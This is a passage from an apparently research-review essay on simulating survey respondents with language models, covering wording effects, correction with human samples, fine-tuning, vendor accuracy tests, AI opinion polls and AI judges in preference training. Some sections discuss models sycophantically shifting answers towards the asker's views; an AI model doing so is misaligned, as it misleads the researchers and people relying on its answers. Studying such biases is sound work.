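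Varying the persona independently of the wording would test whether the model answers for the person or echoes the asker. The word "welfare" shifts Republicans' answers more than those of other Americans, and a model that answers for the person should show a similar difference. A model that echoes the asker should shift by about the same amount for every persona, unless a persona's answers are already near the end of the scale. Personas who disagree with the asker would be especially informative. If a conservative think tank questions a retired union organiser, the organiser's answers should stay the same or move away from the think tank's view, but a sycophantic model would move them towards it.

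The same design needs human participants, because people may react to a think tank's name too. Without them, a smaller gap after naming the source would show that the model used the asker as a cue, but not that it did so more than a person would.

Researchers could check whether the wording changes the imagined person by using Gui and Toubia's method of asking the model to supply details the prompt leaves out. In separate runs, they would show the model each wording and ask how the Ohio woman feels about people on benefits and who is probably asking the question. If her lasting opinions changed with the wording, part of the effect would come from comparing different imagined women. The answers would only be clues, since a model's description of its assumptions may not match what drives its choice.

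Finally, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues propose comparing the same model at successive stages of training. A gap already present in the base model would point to associations in the training text. If the gap appeared only after training on people's preferences, agreement with the user would be the more likely cause, especially if the gap also disappeared when the prompt named a neutral source.

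## Whether human data can correct the reaction

Researchers may be able to correct a model's overreaction to "welfare" without knowing why it happens. Optimists think a better prompt, better settings, a small human sample or further training could correct the reaction. Sceptics reply that nobody can tell whether the correction worked without asking people both versions of the question, and that anyone who has done so already knows how the wording affects people's answers. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary survey questions and psychology experiments, so it applies only indirectly to emotional wording.

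### Rewording the prompt

The easiest fix is to change the question the model sees. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* tried this with ten questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies, on subjects such as refugees, gay marriage and racial diversity. On average, all three models tested leaned further towards the socially acceptable answer than people did.

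The researchers then asked what "this respondent" would think instead of what "you" think. In four of the questions, they also replaced evaluative words such as "good" and "bad" with more neutral ones. The table shows how far each model's answers were from people's on a scale from least to most acceptable, where 0 is a match and 1 is the largest possible difference.

| Model | Original wording | Neutral, third-person wording |
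|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Two of the three models improved, but the results varied so much between questions that most of the gains may not carry over to others. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the third-person phrasing, which may have made the models less likely to echo the asker or led them to predict a person's answer instead of playing a role. Telling GPT-4.1-mini that nobody would judge the answers, a standard assurance in human surveys, made it worse (0.26).

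Neutral wording can help researchers measure public opinion about refugees, but it can remove the effect that a study of wording is meant to measure. If a researcher replaced both "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" with "public assistance" before showing the question to the model, both arms of the experiment would contain the same question. The simulated wording effect would then be zero, whatever the model had learned about the original words.

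The study also compared the models' answers to the new wordings with people's answers to the old ones. If people would answer the softer questions differently too, part of the improvement comes from asking the model a different question. Third-person phrasing carries less of this risk because the prompt can keep the loaded term, as in "Would this respondent say the country spends too much on welfare?" The study did not test whether third-person phrasing brings the gap between models' answers to two loaded wordings closer to the gap between people's answers.

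### Choosing the settings

A researcher could instead keep the question and look for the settings that best reproduce human answers. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) examined how much these settings matter. The first test simulated 85 real people who had filled in two questionnaires, one on whether the world is just and one on their gut feelings about African Americans and European Americans. Cummins varied the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, how much personal detail it received, and whether it saw the items together or separately, which gave 252 configurations.

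Among human respondents, the two questionnaires correlated at 0.26. Across the simulations, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. The most accurate configuration gave 0.24, but raising its temperature from 1 to 1.5 changed the result to −0.18.

A second test repeated part of Argyle and colleagues' study with 66 configurations. That part compared how characteristics such as party and church attendance predict one another in people and in GPT-3. The original simulation's pattern had a correlation of 0.72 with the human one. Among the 53 configurations that gave enough usable answers, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

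Some of the spread in the first test reflects the small human sample. When Cummins repeatedly split the 85 people into random halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, almost as much as a simulated correlation differed from a human one (0.26). However, a researcher can choose a configuration after seeing its result, which isn't possible with a random split.

A study of loaded terms would allow the same freedom. Suppose twenty reasonable prompts give simulated wording effects between 2 and 30 points. A campaign group that wants to show the power of its slogan could publish the prompt that gives 30, describe it accurately and leave out the other nineteen. A rival group could do the same with the prompt that gives 2.

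An honest researcher might instead choose the prompt that best reproduces a known human result, such as the 44-point welfare gap, and then use it on a new term. Cummins tested a version of this, choosing the best configuration on half of the people and checking it on the other half. In the first test, the chosen configuration was within 0.003 of the human correlation in one half and missed it by 0.38 in the other. In the second, with 500 people, the results were much more consistent (0.88 in one half and 0.80 in the other). But the settings that did best in the second test had ranked in the bottom third in the first, so success on one task is a poor guide to success on another.

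Cummins advises researchers to record their settings and their measure of success in advance, report the results of all plausible configurations, and check the one they choose against human data they set aside. These steps would make it harder to pick a convenient result, but the last requires a human survey.

### Adding a human sample

Rectification accepts that the model is wrong and uses people to measure the error. The researcher interviews a sample of people and simulates each of them with a persona. The average difference between the people and their simulated counterparts is an estimate of the model's error. Adding it to the average of a much larger simulated sample gives the corrected figure:

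corrected average = simulated average + (people's average − counterparts' average)

If the people and the extra personas represent the same population, this correction removes the model's bias on average, however large it is. In an invented example, each wording goes to 200 people, the personas matched to them and 10,000 extra personas.

| Share answering yes | Wording A | Wording B | Wording effect |
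|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | 45% | −10 points |
| Their counterparts | 64% | 36% | −28 points |
| Other personas | 65% | 35% | −30 points |
| Rectified | 56% | 44% | −12 points |

The counterparts say yes 9 points too often for wording A and 9 points too rarely for wording B, so the corrected shares are 56 percent (65 − 9) and 44 percent (35 + 9). The simulated effect was three times the human one, and rectification removes most of this exaggeration by reducing the gap between the wordings from 30 points to 12.

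Plain rectification can also make the result less precise. When answers are close to evenly split, their variance is about 0.25, so the standard error for 200 people is √(0.25/200), or 3.5 points. The precision of the rectified figure depends on how much the difference between a person's answer and their simulated counterpart's answer varies. If the two answers correlate at 0.3 within each arm, the variance of the difference is 0.25 + 0.25 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.25, or 0.35. The standard error is then √(0.35/200), or 4.2 points. The 10,000 other personas add almost nothing to this error. When human and simulated answers vary equally, plain rectification is more precise than using people alone only if the correlation is above 0.5.

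A weighted version avoids this loss by relying less on a poor model:

corrected average = people's average + *λ* × (simulated average − counterparts' average)

The weight *λ* runs from 0, where the model is not used, to 1, which gives plain rectification. The best weight in this example is 0.3, which lowers the standard error to √(0.25 × (1 − 0.3²)/200), or 3.4 points. The table gives the standard errors in percentage points. Those for the wording effect are larger because they include uncertainty from both arms.

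| | One wording | Wording effect |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Plain rectification | 4.2 | 5.9 |
| Weighted rectification | 3.4 | 4.8 |

The weighted estimates are 55.3 and 44.7 percent, hardly different from the results for the 200 people in each arm. Weighting improves precision about as much as interviewing 20 more people per arm would. Matching the precision of 200 people would still take at least 182 interviews per arm.

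### Why each wording needs its own people

Suppose the researcher has human answers only for wording A and applies the correction from A to B as well. Subtracting 9 points from both simulated shares gives 56 and 26 percent. The wording effect is still −30 points, because subtracting the same number from both shares doesn't change the difference between them.

Bang, Kim and Min fitted a calibration to the human control group alone, and it did not reduce the exaggeration either. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), a guide to applying the same kind of correction to models that grade text, requires human ratings in every condition of an experiment.

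Correcting simulated answers can also require separate human data for different groups of respondents. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) corrected simulated answers to a diet survey with one adjustment for the whole population. The error fell in six of the seven groups examined but rose among women, from 4.6 to 7.3 percent. Similarly, a correction that gets the average effect of the word "welfare" right could make the estimate for Republicans worse.

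*Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) uses pairs of human and simulated answers from past surveys to predict how hard it will be to correct the simulated answers to a new question. A researcher can then decide how many people to ask about each question without running a pilot. The correction itself still needs people's answers to the new question.

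### How much the simulated answers add

A correlation of 0.3 is a generous assumption. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) examined simulations of 2,058 Americans built from their answers to hundreds of earlier questions. Across twelve psychology experiments, the median correlation between people's responses and their simulated responses within the same experimental arm was 0.028. At that correlation, even perfectly weighted rectification would make an estimate from 200 people only as precise as one from about 200.2 people without simulations.

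One of the twelve experiments tested framing, which is related to emotional wording. The simulated effect matched the human one fairly well (0.94 standard deviations against 0.76), but the correlation between simulated and human answers within arms was 0.003. The simulation roughly reproduced the average reaction but barely predicted which people would answer higher or lower than others who saw the same frame. Wang and colleagues point out that shuffling the simulated answers among respondents would not change the average effect. In another experiment, the simulated effect went in the wrong direction, but the correlation was 0.26, the highest of the twelve, which made that simulation more useful for rectification than the framing one.

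The simulations used GPT-4.1-mini, and a stronger model might do better. In a second test, on how Democrats and Republicans see each other, Wang and colleagues compared six models, including GPT-5.4. Newer models and more detailed personas improved some results but did not reliably reduce the number of people needed.

Other studies have found small gains. Krsteski and colleagues tested one question on diet and two on opinions, using 100 human answers for each and four small models. Without rectification, the simulated averages were off by 35 to 86 percent, depending on the method. Weighted rectification lowered the error to between 3 and 5 percent, but it never improved precision by more than 14 percent more human answers would have. Plain rectification made the estimates less precise than using the human answers alone. Hullman and colleagues describe a larger example, in which David Broska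 and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. The combined estimate was at most as precise as one based on 11,275 human decisions.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* suggests not using a model at all if its squared correlation with people is below 0.2 (a correlation below about 0.45). None of the twelve experiments in Wang and colleagues' first test would pass. Rectification could still be worthwhile when interviews are very expensive. For an ordinary poll on two wordings, though, the sceptics are mostly right, because even though the correction works, nearly all of the information in the corrected result comes from people.

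### Trusting a simulation without correcting it

Many researchers skip the correction and trust a model on some tasks after showing that it resembles people on related ones. Hullman and colleagues call this heuristic validation and contrast it with statistical calibration, which includes rectification. They accept heuristic validation for exploring ideas but not for confirming an effect.

They mainly argue that small errors can still bias the estimate of an effect if the errors differ between the conditions being compared. For example, a model that puts support 2 points too high under one wording and 2 points too low under the other gets the effect wrong by 4 points, while a model that overstates support by 20 points under both wordings gets the effect exactly right.

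To use uncorrected answers safely, a researcher would therefore need to know that the model's error is the same under both wordings. Hullman and colleagues argue that anyone who could be confident of that would no longer need the simulation. A researcher could still use a model to screen fifty draft wordings and test the most promising ones on people, but this would produce many false leads because models tend to show effects where people show none.

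Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, turn the choice into a procedure for companies that simulate consumers. It separates two kinds of error. A simulated panel can contain the wrong mix of people, which reweighting may fix, or it can give the wrong answers for the right people, which reweighting can't fix. The company runs the cheapest checks first:

1. It compares the personas with its real customers. If reweighting 10,000 personas to match the customers leaves the equivalent of fewer than 100, it should walk away.
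2. It runs the same personas on several models. If the models disagree strongly about which groups score highest, it should walk away.
3. It surveys some real customers and checks, group by group, whether differences in simulated answers correspond to differences in real ones. If the relationship is far too weak or reversed in a group, it should walk away for that group.

The company can trust the panel only if the panel passes the check against real customers. To correct the panel, the company also needs a list of everyone it invited to the survey and a record of who answered. The numerical thresholds are rules of thumb.

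The first two checks need no human answers, so they can justify rejecting a panel but not approving it. Agreement between models is also weak evidence. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Falcon-40B all ranked Democrats, independents and Republicans correctly by how warmly they felt towards the Democratic Party. But the simulated Democrats rated the party 90, 84 and 55 on average on a 100-point scale, compared with 73 among real Democrats.

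Approval covers only one family of questions, model version, prompt, population and period, and an important change to any of these requires new checks. Even with a full list of invitations, correction fails if whether people respond depends on the answer they would have given. When Tigre and Souto simulated that situation with real survey data, their 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true average at most 4 percent of the time. A loaded term such as "welfare" could cause this problem if people who dislike welfare were more likely to end the interview on hearing the word.

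The procedure deals with averages, and Tigre and Souto leave experimental effects to future work. A researcher could apply it to each wording separately, but a panel might pass under both wordings and still have errors that differ enough to distort the estimated effect of the wording.

Tigre and Souto also withdrew their earlier correction method after finding that its key term cancelled out and so did not affect the estimate. The method had often seemed to work because most of the estimate came from the average of the human sample.

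### Training on survey answers

Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new data, could be the best reply to the sceptics. A model fine-tuned on millions of real survey answers might learn how people react to wording in general and then predict their reaction to a new term without a new survey. Researchers would need to test this on pairs of wordings absent from the training data.

The published tests don't seem to include pairs of differently worded versions of the same question. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) trained models on questions from Pew's American Trends Panel and tested them on new topics and on the General Social Survey. Compared with the best alternatives, the distance between simulated and human answers was 32 to 46 percent smaller on the new topics and 39 to 42 percent smaller on the General Social Survey. These figures are averages over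 questions and groups, so they don't show whether the models correctly predicted how answers differ between two wordings.

*Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) also found improvements on an unseen survey, and its models did almost as well in Chinese as in English. But a good translation keeps a question's meaning and tone, so the Chinese result doesn't show how the models would react to a loaded term, which changes the tone.

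*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) reports the closest test. The researchers trained a small Llama model on three quarters of the conditions in a large collection of experiments and tested it on the rest, some of which may have differed only in wording. Training improved the model's estimates of how people's answers were distributed in the unseen conditions by 71 percent. However, the model had already seen other conditions from the same experiments, and the figure measures how closely it matched the answers in each condition, not how accurately it predicted the effect of changing the condition. Li and Ji's climate study found that those two kinds of accuracy were almost unrelated.

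Fine-tuning can also remove real differences. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), which used survey data from 12 countries, reports that fine-tuning erased variation between cultures. If fine-tuning draws answers towards a common average, it might also shrink wording effects, though the study did not examine them.

Fine-tuning does not remove the need for correction either. Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 human answers between fine-tuning and rectification, and the error was smallest when they used 200 for fine-tuning and the rest for rectification. *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (2025) also recommends combining the two methods, because each has diminishing returns as more human data is added.

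A direct test could use the eleven items whose wording the General Social Survey varied. Researchers would remove both versions of several items from the training data, including some where the change in wording hardly affected people's answers. They would fine-tune the model on the remaining items and other surveys, then compare how the wording of each removed item shifts the model's answers with how it shifted people's. The test should also include newly written pairs, in case the original model was trained on text about the published ones.

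## Use in policy polling and as feedback for training AI

How closely a simulation must match people's reactions to wording depends on what it is for. In *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026) distinguish between using simulated respondents to generate ideas or check draft questions (exploratory use), to replace a human sample when comparing groups or conditions (substitutive use), and to forecast how a population will respond to a policy or product before its launch (predictive use). They object that people often cite success in exploratory use as support for forecasts. Four of the seven researchers work at Artificial Societies, the company behind the benchmark described earlier.

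### What a wrong reaction would cost

A ministry might test twenty drafts of a question about housing benefit on simulated respondents. If the model exaggerates wording effects, it will flag harmless drafts as loaded, and the ministry will waste some time rewriting them. A model that understates the effects might let a loaded draft through, which is worse, though an experienced question writer would probably catch a word as notorious as "welfare" without help. Real people still answer the final questionnaire, which limits the damage in both cases.

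When a poll replaces its human sample with simulated respondents, there are no human answers to reveal the model's error. If the poll uses only one wording, its headline figure includes the model's reaction to that wording. Comparisons between groups are also distorted if the model overreacts for only one group. For example, if a loaded term lowers support by 40 points among real Republicans and 30 among real Democrats, but by 70 and 30 among simulated ones, the published gap between the parties would be 30 points too wide.

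Kutzner and colleagues want simulated respondents to be as inconsistent as people, but no more so. They cite a 1991 study by Norbert Schwarz and colleagues in which people rated their life in general and one part of it. The two ratings correlated at about 0.32 when the questions were asked in one order and 0.67 in the other. A simulation that gave the same correlation in both orders would look stable but would not show the effect of question order.

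Forecasting is the most demanding use. A government that tests the name of a new benefit on a simulated public might drop a policy that people would have accepted, or launch one that they reject. The government also needs to know what people will do, which can differ from what they tell a pollster. In one study that Kutzner and colleagues cite, the association between beliefs and sharing content was almost perfect in simulated respondents but moderate in people. A loaded name might change what people say about a benefit without changing whether they claim it, and a simulation in which people act on what they say would miss the difference. As far as Kutzner and colleagues know, researchers have tested simulated samples against behaviour only in laboratory tasks and economic games.

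### Verasight's tests

Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people, has repeatedly compared simulated respondents with members of its own panel. It has a commercial reason to find fault with simulations, but it publishes its prompts and much of its question wording. The table shows the average difference, in percentage points, between the shares of simulated and real respondents who chose each answer.

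| Report | Questions | Whole sample | Where the simulation did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | 3 | About 4 on Donald Trump's approval | About 15 among Black and Hispanic respondents |
| September 2025 | 3 | Within 1 on voting for Congress | 11.3 on immigration |
| January 2026 | 52 | 14.5 | 23.4 on health care |
| June 2026 | 16 | 6.6 | 13.8 among Democrats |

Morris, Leff and Enns (2025) first tested GPT-4o-mini in *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*. The model predicted that about a fifth of the people who disapproved of Trump approved of him. It also got the more popular answer wrong on an unfamiliar question about zoning rules, and hardly ever answered "don't know". The researchers then tried using GPT-5, step-by-step reasoning, voting records and each person's view of Trump's tariffs. The set-up that was most accurate on voting for Congress was the least accurate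 on Trump's approval.

The larger test in *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Morris and Leff, 2026) used GPT-5.2 and 2,000 adults. Errors ranged from 2.5 points on restricting Black Lives Matter protests to 33 points on whether employers respect online degrees. The simulation underestimated how many people gave popular answers and overestimated how many gave rare ones. A 10-point gap between two answers among people corresponded to a gap of only about 8.2 points in the simulation. If the same compression applied to two wordings of one question, the 44-point welfare gap would shrink to 36. But this pattern describes differences between questions, and Morris and Leff did not vary the wording of any of them.

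In the most elaborate attempt, *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) tried to build the best simulated poll they could. They drew 1,000 people from census records and used about 15,000 past interviews to predict each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, finances and main source of news. GPT-5.4 then estimated how likely each person was to give each answer. Its estimates came within 2.1 points of the real poll on Trump's approval and 1.8 on voting for Congress, about as close as another real poll of that size would come. The error was 12.8 points on how much people had heard about the American strike in Venezuela, which happened after the model's training. Increasing the sample from 500 simulated people to 5,000 reduced the overall error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points.

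The errors within parties were 10.4 points for independents, 11.7 for Republicans and 13.8 for Democrats, and they partly cancelled out in the national figures. The simulated partisans split too evenly, unlike the overly partisan publics in the experiment with a senator's arguments. One possible reason is that the program predicted party, ideology and vote separately, which may have produced too many liberal Republicans and conservative Democrats.

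None of these reports compares two wordings of the same question, so they can't show whether the simulations reacted correctly to loaded terms. The sixteen questions in the June test differ in tone, but the size of the error doesn't vary with it. The error was 11.0 points for a question about cutting "hundreds of billions of dollars" from social programmes, but only 4.6 for one about whether the military operation in Iran was a good use of "taxpayer dollars". A plain question about making Washington, DC a state had an error of 8.8 points. The errors seem to have depended more on how familiar the issue was than on how charged the wording was.

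### A table of past answers as the rival

A poll simulation can seem accurate because the question is easy to predict. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) therefore compared four models from Anthropic and Meta with much simpler predictors, including a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same demographic traits. The test used ten questions from the General Social Survey and sixteen from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries.

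On the American questions, the best model only tied with the table in predicting individuals' answers. On the international ones, every model was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the simple predictor. The models reproduced the overall distribution of answers, which is what most polls report, reasonably well, but they greatly exaggerated differences between groups. Political leaning explained about 1.5 percent of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks and up to about 67 percent in the simulated answers. The more capable models exaggerated group differences at least as much as the smallest one.

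Chen and colleagues also tested what would happen if a team used the simulations to choose which group to target. The models overstated the gaps between groups by a factor of two to four and identified the wrong group in 50 to 72 percent of cases. On the international questions, they produced divisions between groups that did not exist among real people in up to 41 percent of cases. A campaign that tested a slogan this way might tailor it to a difference of opinion that real voters do not have.

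The lookup table contains only answers to questions people have already been asked, so it has no entry for a new wording. A language model can still produce an answer, and the best argument for using one is that it might predict how the public would react to wording that nobody has tried yet. The benchmark did not test that ability, because each question had only one wording.

### Five ways to ask about AI

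Polls about AI show what such a test would involve. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five American surveys, all with randomly recruited respondents.

Only one of the five polls asks about feelings. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. The others ask what AI does or will do. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) asks whether it does more harm than good. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks about its impact on the United States over the next ten years, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks about good and harm in people's day-to-day lives. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data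 centers* (2026) reports an Ipsos poll that asked people to rate AI as good or bad for society.

| Survey and month in 2026 | Negative | Positive | Middle answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | 52% | 9% | 37% |
| Gallup, May | 39% | 9% | 52% |
| Annenberg, June and July | 39% | 18% | 35% |
| Quinnipiac, March | 55% | 34% | None |
| Ipsos, October | 57% | 42% | None |

Roser concludes that more Americans are negative than positive however the question is worded. A simulated sample could match that conclusion under all five wordings and still be of little use to a pollster, because the positive share ranges from 9 to 42 percent across those wordings.

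The middle answer accounts for much of that range. If the people who chose it had instead split evenly between positive and negative, the positive share would be about 35 percent for both Gallup and Annenberg, close to Quinnipiac's 34. For Pew it would be about 28 percent, with some 70 percent negative. Asking about feelings may therefore draw more negative answers than asking about effects, but this is weak evidence, because people in the middle may not split evenly and the surveys also differ in subject, month and method.

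Pew's own figures show the same pattern. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that in February, 40 percent expected AI's impact on society over the next 20 years to be negative and 16 percent expected it to be positive. The negative answer led by 24 points, compared with 43 on the question about feelings. Again, the questions differ in more than emotion, since one concerns the next two decades and the other daily life now. Second Raven, in *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, describes a wider contrast from 2025, when an Ipsos question about the benefits and drawbacks of AI products split Americans almost evenly.

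People can also hold two feelings at once. Quinnipiac asked the same respondents, in separate questions, how excited and how concerned they were about AI. Thirty-five percent were very or somewhat excited and 80 percent were very or somewhat concerned, so at least 15 percent must have been both. A model that treated excitement and concern as opposites would miss this overlap.

Asking whether people are worried about a risk also sets a different threshold from asking how high they think the risk is. When Quinnipiac asked in September how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned, Roser reports. In the October Ipsos poll, 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI. Both answers can be sincere, because someone can worry about an outcome without thinking it likely. A silicon sample would have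 to reproduce that gap, as well as the difference between how people think AI affects society and how they think it affects them. In the Ipsos poll, 57 percent called AI bad for society and 49 percent called it bad for them personally.

Answers also depend on when a survey is conducted. The share of Pew's respondents who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent the following summer, with no change in the question. A year before the December survey, Pew had used a different version, which began with a definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs". The share was 37 percent then, so the rewording made little visible difference, unless a real change in opinion offset it. A simulated respondent told that it is December 2022 should be much less worried than one told that it is 2026, even if the model's training text contains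 many of the later worries.

Lists of feelings may be even harder for models to simulate. YouGov (2026) let people select every word that described how they felt about advances in AI, and 54 percent chose "cautious", 47 percent "concerned" and 38 percent "skeptical". In Verasight's January test, GPT-5.2 did so badly on questions of this type that Morris and Leff left them out of the main results. It never chose 24 of the 77 options, including one that 40 percent of people selected.

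None of these polls was a split-ballot experiment on emotional wording, so dividing a simulated difference by the difference between two of them would not give a valid effect ratio. A cleaner test would keep Pew's subject and middle answer and change only the emotion words, for example from "excited" and "concerned" to "hopeful" and "worried". It would need about 1,600 people per wording, like the proposed test of "worried", "concerned" and "afraid", and a silicon sample would answer the same two versions.

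### The price of asking people

The main argument for simulation is that such tests are expensive. Morris and colleagues put the cost of their 15,000 interviews at about $65,000 to $70,000, or roughly $4.50 each. Testing fifty wordings on 1,600 people apiece would take 80,000 interviews and cost about $360,000 if each interview tested one wording. Pollsters can put several unrelated experiments into one interview, so the actual cost could be much lower. If a model narrowed the fifty wordings down to five, testing those on people would cost about $36,000. The saving is worthwhile only if the shortlist contains the wordings that matter, and a model that understates wording effects might leave out the most loaded one.

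Simulations are also useful when time is short. If a minister has to name a scheme by Friday, the alternative may be a colleague's guess. Cheap human polls can also be very wrong, so an imperfect simulation could still be more accurate than some of them. Roser mentions an online poll open to anyone in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3 percent when Pew put the question to a randomly recruited panel.

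Even Verasight's researchers, Morris and Leff, accept the method as a supplement or for pilot tests on well-known political topics, as long as accuracy within subgroups isn't critical. Mistakes do the least harm in these uses. Their results give little support for using the method to forecast reactions to a new policy, since the errors were largest on unfamiliar questions and recent events, the topics on which pollsters would most like forecasts.

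### What professional bodies require

Under the revised code of ethics of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2026), AI-generated responses do not count as research participants, and anyone who includes them in a study of public opinion must identify them. The code also covers what a simulated poll may be called, stating that words such as "poll" and "survey" "imply that the primary source of data are from human respondents". Proposed disclosure rules in AAPOR's *Call for Comments* would require researchers to explain how they created an AI-generated sample and report the number of human responses.

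*Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a May 2026 report by Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues on an AAPOR task force, distinguishes testing a questionnaire before a survey, filling in missing answers afterwards and replacing respondents altogether, and regards replacement as the riskiest, according to Ricottone's notes. The notes recommend simulated respondents for finding faults such as broken skip patterns, which send people to the wrong question. A model can find such faults even if it doesn't react to loaded words as a person would.

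Market researchers have similar rules. ESOMAR, an international association for the research industry, revised its joint code with the International Chamber of Commerce in 2025. According to Daily Research News Online, the new version binds all ESOMAR members, defines responsibilities for synthetic data and personas, and stresses transparency and human oversight. The Insights Association's *Code in Action* adds that people who answered one survey may not expect a company to use their answers to build simulated respondents, so consent forms should clearly mention this use. This particularly affects the most promising personas, because they come from long interviews with real people.

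A label saying that respondents were simulated does not show whether their answers would have changed if the question had said "the poor" instead of "welfare". A pollster could show this by also reporting results for a second, more neutral wording and for a placebo change.

### From a judgement to a trained model

Simulated opinion can also shape AI systems. Preference training is the part of post-training that uses people's choices between two replies. Developers train a reward model to give higher scores to the kind of reply people chose. They then adjust the original model to produce higher-scoring replies, with a penalty that limits how far it moves from its starting point.

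With AI feedback, a language model, rather than a person, chooses between two replies. *Constitutional AI*, published by Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic in 2022, is the best-known example. The judging model received a request, two replies and a written principle, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful reply. The probabilities it assigned to the two replies replaced human judgements about harm as training data. The later steps were the same as with human feedback, so any systematic reaction the judging model has to wording can pass into the reward model and then into the finished assistant.

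Developers could also ask a simulated public what the principles should be. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. In a simulated version, a silicon sample would vote on proposed rules, and developers would turn the popular ones into principles for the judge. Loaded words could then affect both how the silicon sample votes on the proposals and how the judge applies the finished principles.

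### Loaded phrasing and model judges

The most direct evidence about emotional wording comes from *Justice or Prejudice?*, which Jiayi Ye and colleagues presented in 2025. They rewrote replies in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone and had language models choose the better reply from each pair. The models tended to prefer replies without emotion. Adding emotion to the better reply generally made the models less accurate, while adding it to the worse one made them more accurate. The study tested the tone of whole replies rather than single loaded terms, and it doesn't establish whether human judges would have reacted less.

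Other recent studies concern models' own verdicts on policies and actions, which are related to a judge's verdicts but not the same. If judges reacted to partisan terms as often as models switched sides in Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' tests, about 1,690 of 10,000 verdicts on such subjects would depend on vocabulary for open-weight models, and 420 for closed ones. Nobody has shown that these rates apply to comparing replies, where the judge sees both texts side by side.

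The wording of a judge's instructions may matter as much as the replies it judges. Some developers give judges a checklist of yes/no questions. Huang found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a strong tendency to answer "no". A judge with that tendency would often answer "no" to both "Is this reply harmful?" and "Is this reply safe?", so the same reply would pass on the first question and fail on the second. This change reverses the question rather than altering its emotional tone, but a developer could easily make it without noticing.

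### How exaggeration could be trained in

No study seems to have followed a loaded word from a judge's verdict to a finished model, so the rest of this argument is inference. The usual mathematics of preference training does show how a judge's exaggeration could grow. Reward models typically assume that the probability of preferring reply A to reply B is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

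where *r_A* and *r_B* are the scores of the two replies. The difference between the scores is therefore the logarithm of the odds that the judge prefers A.

Suppose two replies explain a benefit equally well, but A calls it "assistance to the poor" and B calls it "welfare". In this invented example, people choose A 55 percent of the time and the judge chooses it 75 percent of the time. The odds of choosing A are 1.22 for people and 3 for the judge. The differences in score are the natural logs of these odds, 0.20 and 1.10.

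In the standard method, the trained model's odds of writing A rather than B are, in theory, its original odds multiplied by e^((r_A − r_B)/*β*), where r_A and r_B are the rewards for A and B and *β* is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. If the model originally wrote A and B equally often and *β* is 0.5, its new odds are the square of the odds that A was chosen over B in the training data. A model trained on people's choices would then write A about 60 percent of the time (odds of 1.49). Training on the judge's choices would strengthen the judge's moderate preference for A, and the model would write A 90 percent of the time (odds of 9).

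In real training, a reward model learns from many features at once and might never isolate the word, and developers may stop long before the model reaches the theoretical result. The example also assumes that the judge's preference is consistent. If a judge's reactions to wording were random, they would mostly cancel out over many comparisons and add noise instead of a slant. However, the shifts that Macmillan-Scott and colleagues measured were not random.

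### How flattening could hide an objection

A judge or simulated public that hardly reacts to wording would avoid this problem but could create another. Suppose a company asks whether its assistant may "check in on" employees by reading their messages for signs of distress, then asks again with the word "monitor". Among real people, 70 percent accept the first version and 40 percent the second, but the simulated figures are 68 and 66. The company would conclude that the wording is unimportant and that most people approve. It would miss the 30-point drop among real people, which would have shown that many object to surveillance when the wording makes it explicit.

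A simulation that exaggerates the effect of wording would also mislead the company. If simulated approval fell from 70 to 10 percent, the company might abandon a feature that 40 percent of people would accept even under its harsher name. Or it might publish only the result for "check in on" and claim public support. This would be especially easy with a simulation that agrees with whoever wrote the question.

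AI feedback still has advantages. A model can judge thousands of replies in the time a person takes to read a few, and it spares people from reading disturbing material. Wording affects human judges too, and developers don't always want a model to copy those effects. A judge checking whether a reply gives the right dose of a medicine should ignore the reply's emotional tone. But when developers want to know what the public wants an AI to do, the judge should take into account how the public reacts to the wording, because that reaction is part of the answer.

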